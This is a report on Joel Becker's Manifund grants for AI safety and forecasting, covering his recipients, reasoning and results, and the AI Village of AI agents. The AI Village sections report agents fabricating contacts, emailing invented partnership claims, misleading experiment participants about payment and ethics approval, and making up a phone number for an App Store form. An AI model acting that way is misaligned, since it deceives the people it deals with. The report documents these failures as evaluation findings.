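# Joel Becker's Manifund grants for AI safety and forecasting, 2023 to 2026

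## Becker's role and how a Manifund regrant works

Joel Becker is an economist and AI researcher who has directed about $401,000 in grants through Manifund, an American charity platform where people post projects and donors fund them. Most of the money went to AI safety (work on keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm) and to neighbouring fields such as AI policy and forecasting. Becker is a regrantor, which means Manifund gives him a budget of donated money and lets him choose who receives it. A regrant is a grant that a regrantor recommends and that Manifund then checks, approves and pays. Becker made $51,000 of regrants in a round that began in 2023, and $350,180 in a second round between July 2025 and April 2026. He explained most of his choices, including his doubts, in public comments on the project pages.

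### From donor to recipient

Manifund launched the programme in 2023 with about $2 million, $1.5 million of it from one anonymous donor, and 14 regrantors holding budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. It borrowed the model from the FTX Future Fund, a far larger fund that had given out about $100 million in six months before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. A regrant goes through five steps:

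1. A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity. The donor can choose which regrantors get it or leave the split to Manifund.
2. A regrantor finds a project, usually by talking to someone who might run it, or picks one from the proposals that people post on the site.
3. The regrantor sets an amount and writes up the reasons in public.
4. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, legitimate and within the charity's mission.
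5. Manifund credits the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money.

Manifund can veto any grant for any reason but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement, so in practice the regrantor decides. Grants can go to individuals, charities and, after extra checks, companies, but not to political campaigns. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund reviews those more closely. Manifund publishes who gave each grant, who received it, how much it was and why it was made, and tells people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

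Much of what Manifund offers is handling paperwork. Many good small grants go to people with no charity behind them, such as a researcher who needs travel money or three months' salary, but most of the accounts through which wealthy donors give can pay only registered charities. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* explains that the platform takes on the legal sponsorship, gets the agreements signed and sends the transfers. Manifund also offers speed. In 2023 it expected a grant to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, and by 2025 it could, when it had to, get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation.

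### Why give the money to part-timers

Manifund gave $6 million in 2025, according to its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), while Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave $409 million. Coefficient Giving also has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff on AI, and a donor might reasonably ask why a volunteer with a day job should do better than those professionals.

Manifund's 2026 argument for regranting rests on diminishing returns: "Many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." A professional funds the best available proposals first, then spends the last of the budget on the weakest ones that still pass. Someone new, with different colleagues and a different specialism, may know of one or two excellent opportunities that no foundation has noticed. If many such people get small budgets, each spends mainly on their best ideas. This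 advantage should shrink as any one person's budget grows, and Becker's second budget was seven times the size of his first.

Another argument for regranting is that a regrantor decides alone, which makes it easier to back a long shot that a committee would water down or refuse. A regrantor also has the money already in hand and can approach people who never thought of applying. Manifund wants its grants to make a large difference compared with what would have happened without them, so it prefers grants that are small, fast and local to the regrantor's network, and it mostly avoids inviting people who already have easy access to other funders' money.

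Its main evidence is Timaeus, a research group to which four regrantors, not including Becker, gave $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the early money as if it had bought shares, calculates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, and points out that this is more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had to spend in total. The calculation shows that regrantors found a group early that a bigger funder later valued highly, but it doesn't measure how much safer anyone is. Manifund also picked the example for a fundraising appeal.

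The objections concern who the regrantors are and how active they are. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by someone who maintained a list of such funders for several years, calls the quality of Manifund's choices "extremely variable". The reviewer thinks that several of the regrantors with the best technical judgement make few grants, and that Manifund chose others for their high profile. Applicants cannot tell whether anyone with a budget will read their proposal. Manifund replied that its regrantors were less active than it would like and that they make many of their grants in the last months of the year. It defended its choices and asked the reviewer to judge regrantors by their grants rather than their "vibe".

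The reviewer objects to some regrantors mainly because of what they believe and build, so part of the dispute over quality is about AI strategy. The complaint about activity is easier to check, and it is correct. Manifund announced ten regrantors, including Becker, at the start of its 2025 cycle. Three of the ten do not appear among the 146 grants in *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public index for that cycle, while Ryan Kidd, a regrantor outside the ten, accounts for 38.

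*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* repeats the point about unread proposals and adds that applicants have no way to share private circumstances with Manifund. The piece argues for a rival, the Long-Term Future Fund, but both points follow from Manifund's own rules. Commenters on the 2023 launch had also worried that the first regrantors came largely from one social circle in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that Manifund's own staff held budgets. Manifund accepted the point about geography and said that its staff needed to make grants to build a good tool for making them. Regranting relies on personal networks, so it will keep producing conflicts of interest, meaning personal or professional ties that could bias a regrantor towards a recipient. Publishing the reasons for grants lets outsiders look for such ties but does not remove them.

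### Becker's background

Becker came to grantmaking from academic economics. He studied at Bristol, held a research fellowship at Harvard and the National Bureau of Economic Research, did graduate research at New York University and visited Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, according to AI Engineer's *Joel Becker*, a conference biography. Manifund announced him as a regrantor in July 2023, before he worked full time in AI safety. It cited his wide connections and his record on Manifold, where he had once been the most profitable forecaster. Manifold is a prediction market that shares a founder with Manifund.

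That changed in 2025, when Becker joined the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that runs evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. There he co-led a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The result applies to those developers and to early-2025 tools. It also helps explain why, in his second round of grants, Becker favoured tests that resemble real work more than tidy benchmarks do.

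Becker also worked on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, and several of the grants depend on it. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given chance of success, usually 50%. Suppose a model succeeds at nine in ten of the tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours, and one in ten of those that take three working days. Its 50% time horizon is two hours. METR fits a falling curve to results like these, in effect p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t the human time, b the steepness of the fall and h the horizon; when t equals h, p is one half. The model may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and its horizon doesn't measure how long it can run unattended. An employer also can't give it every two-hour job, since it fails half of the two-hour tasks, and the test tasks leave out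 most of the background knowledge that real jobs need. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR researchers have measured horizons for operating a computer by sight that were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Becker left METR between late April and early September 2026, after nearly all of the grants and probably after every one. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Reconciling Impressive AI Benchmark Performance with Limited Developer Productivity Impacts* (2026), the notice for a seminar on 16 March 2026, introduces him as METR staff, and METR's *Joel Becker* still listed him as current on 27 April. By 5 September METR had changed the entry to "Former Technical Staff". In the second half of the year Manifund described him as "now working at Anthropic", the AI company, but did not say when he started. His Manifund profile still listed METR as his employer in late November.

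### The plan at the start

Becker published a plan on that profile when he began. He put having a good funding system for AI and biosecurity as a whole ahead of the apparent return on his own grants. This matters when reading his record, because some of the work he planned would earn him no credit, such as sharing information with other regrantors or posting an evaluation of a project that somebody else then funds.

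Becker thought his advantage was an unusually large professional network. He also said he had no serious expertise in any one area, and concluded that he should back people more than projects. He therefore had reason to be wary of two kinds of grant. Some depend on a technical view about which research agenda is best, which a specialist would judge better. Others are so obviously good that another funder will pay for them, and his example was a career-change grant for an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. He wanted to fund what others would miss, such as requests too small or too politically awkward for a foundation, and people who were little known or had not realised they could ask.

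Becker also planned to work quickly, ask questions in public and invite criticism of his reasoning. He would sometimes give a small sum to signal interest without fully endorsing a project. Funders often wait for one another to go first, and he hoped to prevent this by showing them, with a grant of $1,000 and a comment, for example, that somebody had looked at the project. He later decided that he had been wrong about the network but right about most of his other points.

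### The ledger

The table shows the total paid to each recipient, based on the payments listed on Becker's Manifund profile page, *Joel Becker*. "Bridge funding" in the largest entry means money that keeps a group running until it can raise a larger grant.

| Round | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChinaTalk (Jordan Schneider) | Reporting on China and AI | $17,550 | 34% |
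| First | Good Ancestors Policy (Greg Sadler) | Running costs | $10,000 | 20% |
| First | ALERT (Nuño Sempere) | Starting an emergency-response team | $8,000 | 16% |
| First | Robert Long | Research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | 14% |
| First | Holly Elmore | Organising for a moratorium on frontier AI | $2,500 | 5% |
| First | The Base Rate Times (Marcel van Diemen) | Forecasting website | $2,500 | 5% |
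| First | Zhonghao He | Linking neuroscience to the study of neural networks' inner workings | $1,750 | 3% |
| First | Alexa Pan | Explainer on a Chinese cybersecurity body | $1,500 | 3% |
| **First** | **Total** | | **$51,000** | |
| Second | Sean Peters and Lyptus Research | Career change ($32,000), cyber evaluations ($41,000), bridge funding ($149,980) | $222,980 | 64% |
| Second | AI Digest | AI explainers and the AI Village, where AI agents pursue open-ended goals together in public | $71,700 | 20% |
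| Second | Parker Whitfill | General career support | $38,000 | 11% |
| Second | Theia Vogel | Experiments with language models | $17,500 | 5% |
| **Second** | **Total** | | **$350,180** | |

The first total leaves out $1,500 that Becker sent to another regrantor, Renan Araujo, who sent him the same amount. Becker spent all the money he had available, since the total equals his $50,000 budget plus a $1,000 gift from another user.

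Manifund funded the second budget in stages, with $100,000, then $50,000 twice, and finally $150,000 in April 2026. Becker gave almost exactly that last amount to Lyptus the same month. The average recipient got about $6,400 in the first round and about $88,000 in the second. The plan had been built around small gaps and signals, but it became closer to backing a few people heavily. One of them, Peters, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the money.

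Regrantors gave about $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, which ran to mid-2026, and Becker gave roughly a sixth of that. Based on the entries in Manifund's index, only Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave more, at about $450,000. Becker's 11 payments averaged $32,000, compared with $14,000 across the programme.

Becker's profile shows no grants for about a year and a half before July 2025, and none after April 2026, although Manifund praised him in 2026 as a regrantor in "every year of the program". In late November 2026 the profile showed an unspent balance of $99,164. All but $1,220 of that came from a single deposit of $97,944 in the middle of the month. The same sum had arrived in the summer and left about a month later. The November deposit is labelled "Manifund Bank", like Becker's earlier budgets, so it may be a third budget, but Manifund names neither a donor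 nor a purpose.

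## The first budget: eight small grants in 2023

Becker made most of his first eight grants in the second half of 2023. Nearly half the money went to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, and to Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Manifund listed both among its six "top hits" in a 2026 appeal to donors, after asking an AI tool to rank all its past regrants in hindsight. Because Manifund was raising money, its account needs checking against other evidence and against how each recipient was doing before Becker's grant.

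### ChinaTalk

Jordan Schneider had been running ChinaTalk part-time for about six years when he applied in 2023. ChinaTalk's *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI* reports 26,000 subscribers and an annual budget of $35,000, funded by subscriptions and occasional advertisements. Schneider supported himself with corporate consulting. He asked for $150,000 so he could stop consulting and hire a researcher for a year, at $85,000, to cover AI safety in China.

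Becker was a long-time listener and thought the subject very important. He worried, for example, that military competition could push governments to hand critical systems over to AI, and thought it would help to know more about what China might do. But he found the proposal unfocused and couldn't tell whether Schneider mainly wanted to influence officials, inform the public or train young analysts. He was also suspicious that such a good opportunity was still available. He wondered why nobody had funded it if it was the best English-language coverage of China he could find, and why Schneider didn't have an important government job if he really advised senior officials. He thought people who knew more about China might have already decided that Schneider wasn't much of an expert.

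A call with Schneider settled most of this. Becker came away believing that funders had stayed out for reasons that had little to do with quality. Philanthropists avoid China partly because they lack the expertise to judge work on it and partly because the subject is politically awkward. Advertisers can be nervous for similar reasons. Donors in effective altruism, the movement that provided much of the early money for AI safety, also avoid anything that resembles an AI race between countries. Becker thought that worry was probably misplaced here, because Schneider was trying to improve information about China, not arguing for a race. If anything, these explanations made Becker keener to fund Schneider, since the other funders' reasons didn't apply to him.

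Schneider had also only just started asking for donations. Until then he had been employed or looking for jobs, and he had hoped subscriptions would cover the work. This weakens the argument that Becker filled a gap, because some funders may never have heard from Schneider.

Becker also learned that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider a grant that small. Schneider had left this endorsement out of the application. Becker reasoned that a manipulative applicant would have put it in the first few lines, and concluded that Schneider was just bad at writing proposals for Manifund. The grant still seemed too good to be true, so Becker asked two people he trusted: a China expert who had once expressed mild doubts about Schneider's technical knowledge, and a senior researcher who had advised Becker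 on an earlier selection process. Both were excited about the grant.

Becker offered ChinaTalk $10,000 and called it "perhaps the best grant opportunity on Manifund to date". He said he would press other regrantors to bring the total to at least $50,000. When he later offered another $5,000, he wrote that he had become "more bearish", without saying why, though he still broadly agreed with his first assessment. He then made three small payments of $1,000, $650 and $900, which look like the remains of his budget. Evan Hubinger, another regrantor, gave nearly $20,000, bringing the regrantors' total to about $37,000.

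ChinaTalk did well afterwards. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review Manifund published in 2025 while looking for donors, Richardson reported that it had 51,000 subscribers and a team of six. Richardson was particularly impressed by its reporting on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose rise surprised most of the West in January 2025. ChinaTalk had been covering the company before then, and it published an English translation of an interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. By 2026, according to Manifund, ChinaTalk had five full-time staff and money from three larger funders: Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving.

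The growth in readers is hard to credit to the grant. Schneider wrote in his application that the audience had grown by 140% in the previous year. If that refers to subscribers, ChinaTalk gained about 15,000 of them in the year before any grant, and then about 25,000 in the next two years or so. It would probably have kept growing without the grant. Becker's $17,550 equaled half of the old annual budget, so the money more plausibly let Schneider do less consulting and more reporting at a time when no other funder was paying.

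Some evidence of ChinaTalk's standing comes from outside Manifund. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, carries episodes of the podcast, such as *Manus*, Schneider's episode on a Chinese AI agent. ChinaTalk now publishes AI coverage by several writers, whereas in 2023 Schneider had two part-time editors who each worked about five hours a week. ChinaTalk also claims on its own promotional page that senior White House staff and officials at every relevant American agency read it.

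### Robert Long

Long asked for money because Becker encouraged him to. Earlier in 2023 Becker had heard him describe experiments on AI consciousness that nobody could do without access to the most advanced models. Long had good contacts at the leading AI companies, and he needed only a desk, use of the models and very little engineering help. He had decided not to ask because he was busy, he thought the request might annoy people, and a similar request had been more or less refused a couple of months before. Becker called it "preposterous" that one of the world's leading experts, who thought there was a worrying chance of conscious AI in the near future, was unsure whether to ask for a desk. Becker thought Long should be considering whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

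Long, in *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, proposed a smaller step. He asked for five weeks' salary to write a strategy for the field and to spend more time on experiments. (A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake.) Becker's comment on the project divided Long's current work into four parts:

- a paper with Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, which was the kind of empirical work Becker wanted more of;
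- a paper with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, which interested Becker less because it involved no experiments;
- interviews and articles about a report on AI consciousness that Long had recently released;
- looking for jobs and funding.

Becker wanted to buy Long out of the last two, which took about 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over five weeks. He rounded this up to 120 hours to allow for expenses and underestimates, for a total of $7,200 at $60 an hour. Other donors gave about $4,800 more.

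Becker had three doubts about the grant. Long didn't exactly need the money, though Becker thought people should be paid for important work. The grant could change only part of how Long spent his time. Becker also felt "extremely out-of-my-depth" on the subject, so he was relying on Long to make sensible decisions. He disclosed that the two had been housemates for a couple of months in early 2023, which created a conflict of interest but was also how he learned of the opportunity. Becker later considered this grant his best, and a rule against funding friends and former housemates would have prevented it.

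In his report on Manifund's *Robert Long* page, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He said he had spent more time on the empirical work, as Becker wanted, and had finished the paper with Perez on whether an AI system's statements about itself can help people judge its moral status. That paper led to further research, including a 2024 paper by Binder and colleagues on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. The paper with Perez was under way before the grant, so Becker's money probably helped Long finish it sooner. Long didn't mention the strategy document, which had been first on his list of goals.

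About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing and moral status of AI systems. Manifund reports that Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. It also credits Eleos with the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In a welfare evaluation, researchers look for signs that a model has preferences or experiences that people should take into account.

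Sources outside Manifund confirm that Eleos matters in its small field. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey of empirical work, names it as one of the dedicated organisations that have formed around the question. In *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness*, Rodriguez (2026) interviewed Long for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and disclosed her own conflict of interest. Eleos had three people when she recorded the interview in November 2025.

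Long also became a lead author of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024). The report argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", and that AI companies have a responsibility to act on it now. Its ten authors include David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of consciousness, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. The report grew from the kind of conceptual work with Sebo that had excited Becker less than the experiments did.

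Long would very likely have stayed in the field without Becker, since he already had a doctorate supervised by Chalmers and had led a research group on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute. A grant for 120 hours of work also can't explain an organisation that raised $2 million. Becker's advice may have mattered more than his money, since he thought Long should consider starting a research group and Long later did. But in his report, Long credits the grant with the paper and doesn't connect it to Eleos.

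### The other six grants

Becker's first regrant was $2,500 to Holly Elmore, towards a campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI development. Elmore had asked Manifund for $85,000 to cover six months of salary, travel and events. She thought people working on AI safety had neglected the public, and that "pause until it's safe" was a message ordinary voters could understand and support. Becker's main reason seems to have been that political work like this is hard to fund through philanthropy. Even Manifund was unsure whether a charity could pay for it, and Elmore (2023) raised the problem herself before limiting the proposal to activities a charity may fund.

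The proposal also discusses an objection known as hardware overhang. During a moratorium on training models with more computing power, researchers could keep finding better methods. When the moratorium ended, developers could combine those methods with much more computing power, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to respond. Elmore took this seriously but saw no better option than buying time.

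Readers of a Manifund newsletter then argued about the strength of the evidence for Elmore, and mainly about whether Manifund had oversold her while asking readers for money. Manifund had called her record "stellar" and cited her launch of a GoFundMe page as a sign of entrepreneurial spirit. One commenter, a self-described fan of Elmore, replied that anyone can launch a GoFundMe and doubted that Manifund knew much about her earlier work at Harvard. The commenter expected the campaign to mostly fail, because most advocacy does, but agreed that the grant might still look reasonable a year later. Elmore partly sided with the critic and said that her previous research job had not been unusually impactful.

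Elmore and the PauseAI movement were holding protests by October 2023, according to Scene Wiki's *Holly Elmore*, an index of posts on a popular blog. She later founded PauseAI US. The Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* describes the group as educating the public and lobbying for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. PauseAI US later had directors of operations and organising, and one donor gave it $90,000. Becker had given about 3% of what Elmore originally asked for, so his grant was closer to a public signal of interest than to real support.

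Becker gave $10,000 for running costs to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group led by Greg Sadler. Another Manifund regrantor, who gave the group $5,000, endorsed two of Becker's reasons: Sadler understood Australian policymaking well, and leaving the group's work unfunded would create terrible incentives. Becker doubted that Australian policy was especially important for reducing catastrophic risks. The other regrantor partly shared this doubt and also thought the group might close anyway. Sadler soon received $65,000 for policy advocacy in Australia from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Scene Wiki's *Greg Sadler* dates the award to February 2024. The programme chose Sadler on the recommendation of a colleague, Nathan Ashby, whom it had funded before. In its explanation on Manifund, it credits Ashby's team with influencing government policy on pandemics, charitable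 tax deductions and AI safety. Those successes came from the earlier funding, so they are little evidence of what Becker's $10,000 achieved.

Becker gave $8,000 in three payments to Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, to start an emergency-response team called ALERT. Manifund's *ALERT* page describes a plan to have forecasters watch for signs of a catastrophe and to recruit reservists who could leave their jobs to respond. Several people had tried versions of the idea and given up. Becker liked that Sempere was willing to take responsibility for it, and that such a team could be useful even if AI caused an unforeseen kind of disaster. But he admitted he had given almost no thought to who should lead it. He understood that Open Philanthropy was holding out for an exceptional leader, and he suspected it distrusted outsiders too much, but said he might be wrong about both. He disclosed that Sempere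 was a friend and that one of his own projects, Dendritic, did similar work on biological threats.

The forecasting group Sentinel grew out of this project. Sempere's progress reports for the ALERT grant describe Sentinel's website, foresight team and weekly minutes, and Sentinel later addressed a fundraiser to people who had followed it "since the original Manifund proposal". Sentinel found a second founder, Rai Sur, and later raised more on Manifund, including one donation of $50,000. Sempere said the early money had made him more excited about the project and helped its supporters coordinate.

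Becker had worried that ALERT might raise an alarm that nobody could act on. Something like this happened, as Sempere reported that forecasting went very well but the response team developed more slowly, despite a trial run during Iran's attacks on Israel. He was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than that it could do anything about one.

Zhonghao He, a researcher at Cambridge, received $1,750 to connect neuroscience with interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. He would not have asked for funding without Becker's prompting. The project produced a paper with many co-authors. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a framework and methods from neuroscience to study artificial networks. Zhonghao He also gave a workshop talk and told Manifund that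 the next step was experiments, which would need new funding. This is a good return on $1,750, at least in published work.

Alexa Pan, then an undergraduate at Yale, received $1,500 to write an explainer on CNCERT, a Chinese cybersecurity body that was becoming important in AI regulation. She planned to finish by mid-February 2024, according to *Explainer and analysis of CNCERT/CC (国家互联网应急中心)*. The money came through the Aurora Scholarship, which Becker and another regrantor, Renan Araujo, had set up for people who were from China or had lived there. They invited nine people to propose projects of four to eight weeks, each with a supervisor, and hoped the experience would help them get into a doctoral program or a think-tank job. Araujo matched Becker's $1,500. Pan's supervisor was Matt Sheehan, a well-regarded China analyst. There seems to be no public copy of the explainer. Manifund's *Alexa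 Pan* page shows that she withdrew the full $3,000 about two years after receiving it, and it includes no report on the work.

Marcel van Diemen received $2,500 for The Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts from prediction markets. He had not claimed the money when Becker reviewed the round. Manifund now lists it as a completed donation, but nothing public shows what it paid for. Sempere, another regrantor considering the project, told Manifund that he saw potential but would want specific commitments before giving it more.

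### Becker's review of the round

Becker reviewed the grants soon after making them. (He wrote that the round took place in the second half of 2022, but meant 2023.) His professional network had mattered much less than he expected. Only the grant to Good Ancestors Policy came from asking people for recommendations, and only Long's came from something he already knew privately. He offered three explanations. Good opportunities tend to come up in face-to-face conversation, and he had less of that than usual in 2023. People with an idea for a new organisation don't bring it to someone with part of $50,000 to spend. And the people he asked weren't used to thinking up new projects, so they suggested ones they already knew. For example, the person who recommended Sadler had funded Sadler before.

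Becker was happier with his strategy of filling gaps. Elmore and Schneider were hard for other philanthropists to support, while Long, He and Pan asked for funding only because of him. He believed Open Philanthropy had more or less declined to fund ALERT and Good Ancestors Policy. He was the first donor to nearly all eight, and most had gone on to raise significant money elsewhere. ChinaTalk was the main exception at the time, but it later found larger funders. This record is decent evidence that he found people before others did, but weaker evidence that their work was valuable, because some later funders may have relied on the judgment of earlier ones.

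Becker also chose not to fund some projects he liked. He was excited about one from Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, but thought that more expert funders could evaluate it with less effort, and they did fund it. He was more critical of other regrantors' choices. More than 30% of Manifund's money had gone to three recipients: MATS, which trains AI safety researchers; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and the Long-Term Future Fund. Becker considered this a bad sign because he didn't think any of them particularly needed regrantors. Manifund later named Apollo one of its successes, but conceded that the grants were "less exciting" because Apollo already had $2 million from larger funders.

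Becker chose more carefully because he felt responsible for whether a project happened, he didn't want to look foolish in front of colleagues, and nobody had already approved the projects for him. His own giving seemed complacent by comparison. He planned to stop his recurring donations and give larger sums less often, after more thought.

Becker estimated that the necessary work took about 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85, not counting extra time he spent because he enjoyed it and wanted to learn. That is about seven hours per grant, or one hour for every $860 he gave away. He said he would be comfortable distributing about $1 million part-time. He would happily have given another $150,000 to the projects he had already funded, and he had passed up more than $200,000 in other large grants he would have liked to make.

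Yet Becker thought his returns had fallen sharply after about the first $10,000, though the later grants were still worth making. Long's grant was by far the best, and he had wanted to make it from the first day. After that, donors were relying on his taste rather than on anything he privately knew. He expected the same of other regrantors, because each knows of only a few good opportunities. Their early grants therefore look unusually strong and overstate how well they would use more money. Manifund's case for regranting rests on a person's first $100,000 of grants, and Becker estimated that his private knowledge had covered about a tenth of that.

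## 2025: the AI Village, a model researcher and an economist

Becker began making grants again in July 2025. In 2023 he had said that he had no serious expertise in any one area, but he was now working on AI evaluations at METR, and that work shaped his choices. He funded an unusual way of testing AI agents, a programmer recommended by a METR colleague, and an economist he was already writing papers with.

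### AI Digest and the AI Village

AI Digest is a website of interactive explainers about what AI can do. Its best-known project is the AI Village, in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue open-ended goals together in public. Three people at Sage, an American charity, ran the site in 2025. Becker gave AI Digest $20,000 in July, two payments of $10,000 each in October, and $31,700 in December. These grants totaled $71,700, about 73% of what AI Digest raised on Manifund.

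Each agent in the Village is an ordinary language model, such as Claude or Gemini, connected to a Linux computer. The Village's software sends the model a description of its situation, its goal, its saved notes and the latest events. The model replies with one action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen or a message to the group chat. The software carries out the action, sends back a screenshot, and repeats the cycle. About every 40 actions, it prompts the agent to write down whatever it will need later. The agent then loses access to everything else, so a mistake in the notes can last for months.

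Sage's staff set the goals, which have included raising money for charity and organising a park cleanup. The Village opened in April 2025 with four agents running for two hours each weekday. At first, anyone watching could write to the agents. Viewers helped, distracted and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to the public in mid-2025 to see what the agents would do alone.

#### Why Becker wanted to fund it

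Becker's work at METR had made him keen on tests "in the wild". Most benchmarks use self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is rarely like that. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate what a model can do elsewhere, because developers can train it to do well on tasks precise enough to mark automatically. Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability, for example when an agent fails because of a login check unrelated to the skill being tested.

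They recommend also giving agents a few long, real tasks and reading the records closely. In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable piece of human help. The records showed that it had also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass-or-fail test would have missed. They count the Village as an example of this approach, though one of the 18 authors, Shoshannah Tekofsky, works on it.

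With his first payment, Becker asked Sage to favour the Village over its other explainers, which he thought were well made but less neglected. He left the final decision to the team. He also disclosed that he was friends with two of Sage's founders, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, but didn't consider this a serious conflict of interest.

By October he had a stronger argument. He thought it was "crazy" that AI systems were close to mastering nearly all the difficult technical benchmarks yet couldn't carry out basic experiments. He may have been thinking of a recent study designed by the Village's agents, who recruited 39 people but had no control group. Becker thought exploring such failures would reveal a lot about what AI can and can't do.

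He also said that the Village "currently isn't doing a great job at science". He didn't know whether its set-up got the best performance from the models, and the effective sample was tiny. He blamed this partly on a shortage of staff time. He also suspected, though he said he was speculating, that funders and Sage saw the project mainly as publicity and so had too little ambition for it as research. In December he gave what he called the rest of his budget and complained that so few others agreed with him.

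#### Whether Manifund should have paid

Becker's money was a small part of what Sage wanted. AI Digest asked for $0.8 million to continue at its current size for a year, $1.5 million to add two people, or $2.3 million to grow faster. Becker's contribution was about 9% of the smallest budget and 3% of the largest. It was more than the $50,000 a year that the smallest budget allowed for running the models.

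Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, worried that other funders could easily consider this grant, according to Becker. Chen had already praised Sage's work and given it about $10,000, so his concern was about who should pay. He had a good point, because Open Philanthropy had given AI Digest $550,000 the year before, and in June 2025 its grant investigator was leaning towards covering most or all of the smallest budget. Sage estimated that this would leave a gap of at most $80,000. In 2023 Becker had criticised other regrantors for supporting organisations that didn't particularly need them, and this grant was open to the same criticism.

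Becker replied that the usual funders were judging the Village as publicity and undervaluing it as science, so he wanted to push them in a better direction. His case therefore depends more on whether extra money improved the Village's research than on whether the Village would have survived without him.

Two other donors gave money outside Manifund. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave $100,000. He also advises the Village, so his support isn't independent. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, gave $25,000 and agreed with Becker about the Village's scientific potential. He thought watching different models work on the same goal could reveal differences in their personalities, and he wanted someone to write up what regular viewers had noticed.

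Some people in AI safety object that better tests of agents may do harm. A good test shows developers where their agents fail and gives them something to train against, which could speed up the technology that worries safety researchers. Kokotajlo considered this the main way the Village could do harm. He supported the Village anyway because the same argument would count against METR and every other serious evaluation group, and because he thought people would make better decisions if they saw what AI could do.

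His reply won't persuade anyone who also has doubts about METR. But the danger is greatest with tests that a company can run thousands of times, and a week of fundraising by one group of agents is hard to repeat that often. The Village was a poor training target for much the same reason that it was poor science, so the larger samples and more reliable set-up Becker wanted from Sage would also have made it more useful to AI developers.

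#### What the agents did

Between April and December 2025, Sage gave 16 goals to 19 models. The table shows some of the results Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

| Goal | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | About $2,000 | Viewers could still advise the agents |
| Hold a live event | 23 people came to a San Francisco park | One model invented a list of 93 contacts, which wasted more than eight hours of every agent's time |
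| Sell merchandise | About $200 in sales | Sage closed the public chat partway through |
| Run an experiment on people | 39 participants | No control condition, and staff had to stop the agents misleading participants about payment and ethics approval |
| Write a newsletter | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular one | Viewers of the Village were often the audience |
| Play chess | Some wins by checkmate | All of these came from using a chess program |

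The agents also made many false claims. Claude models tried to send about 300 emails, most with invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the other addresses didn't exist. Sage then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the models' written reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. This count understates the agents' dishonesty, since they often made false claims without any sign of intent in their reasoning.

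Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 made eight. OpenAI's o3 had a habit of abandoning its goal to work on spreadsheets, which the later GPT-5.2 didn't repeat. Becker's remark about basic experiments therefore describes the agents of 2025 and not necessarily later ones.

In 2026 Sage repeated the charity goal with more capable models, which raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the main reason is that fewer people were following along. The public could no longer talk to the agents, a fundraiser run by AI was less novel, and the agents promoted it mostly to other AI agents. Too much had changed between the two fundraisers to compare the models by their totals.

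#### Did it become better science?

Sage looked into Becker's doubt about the set-up. It added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in different software based on Anthropic's Claude Code, and watched both for four months. Binksmith says in *How the AI Village works* that the staff noticed no major difference, and concludes that the Village probably shows most of what the models can do. This is useful evidence, but it rests on the staff's impressions rather than measurements and covers only one model.

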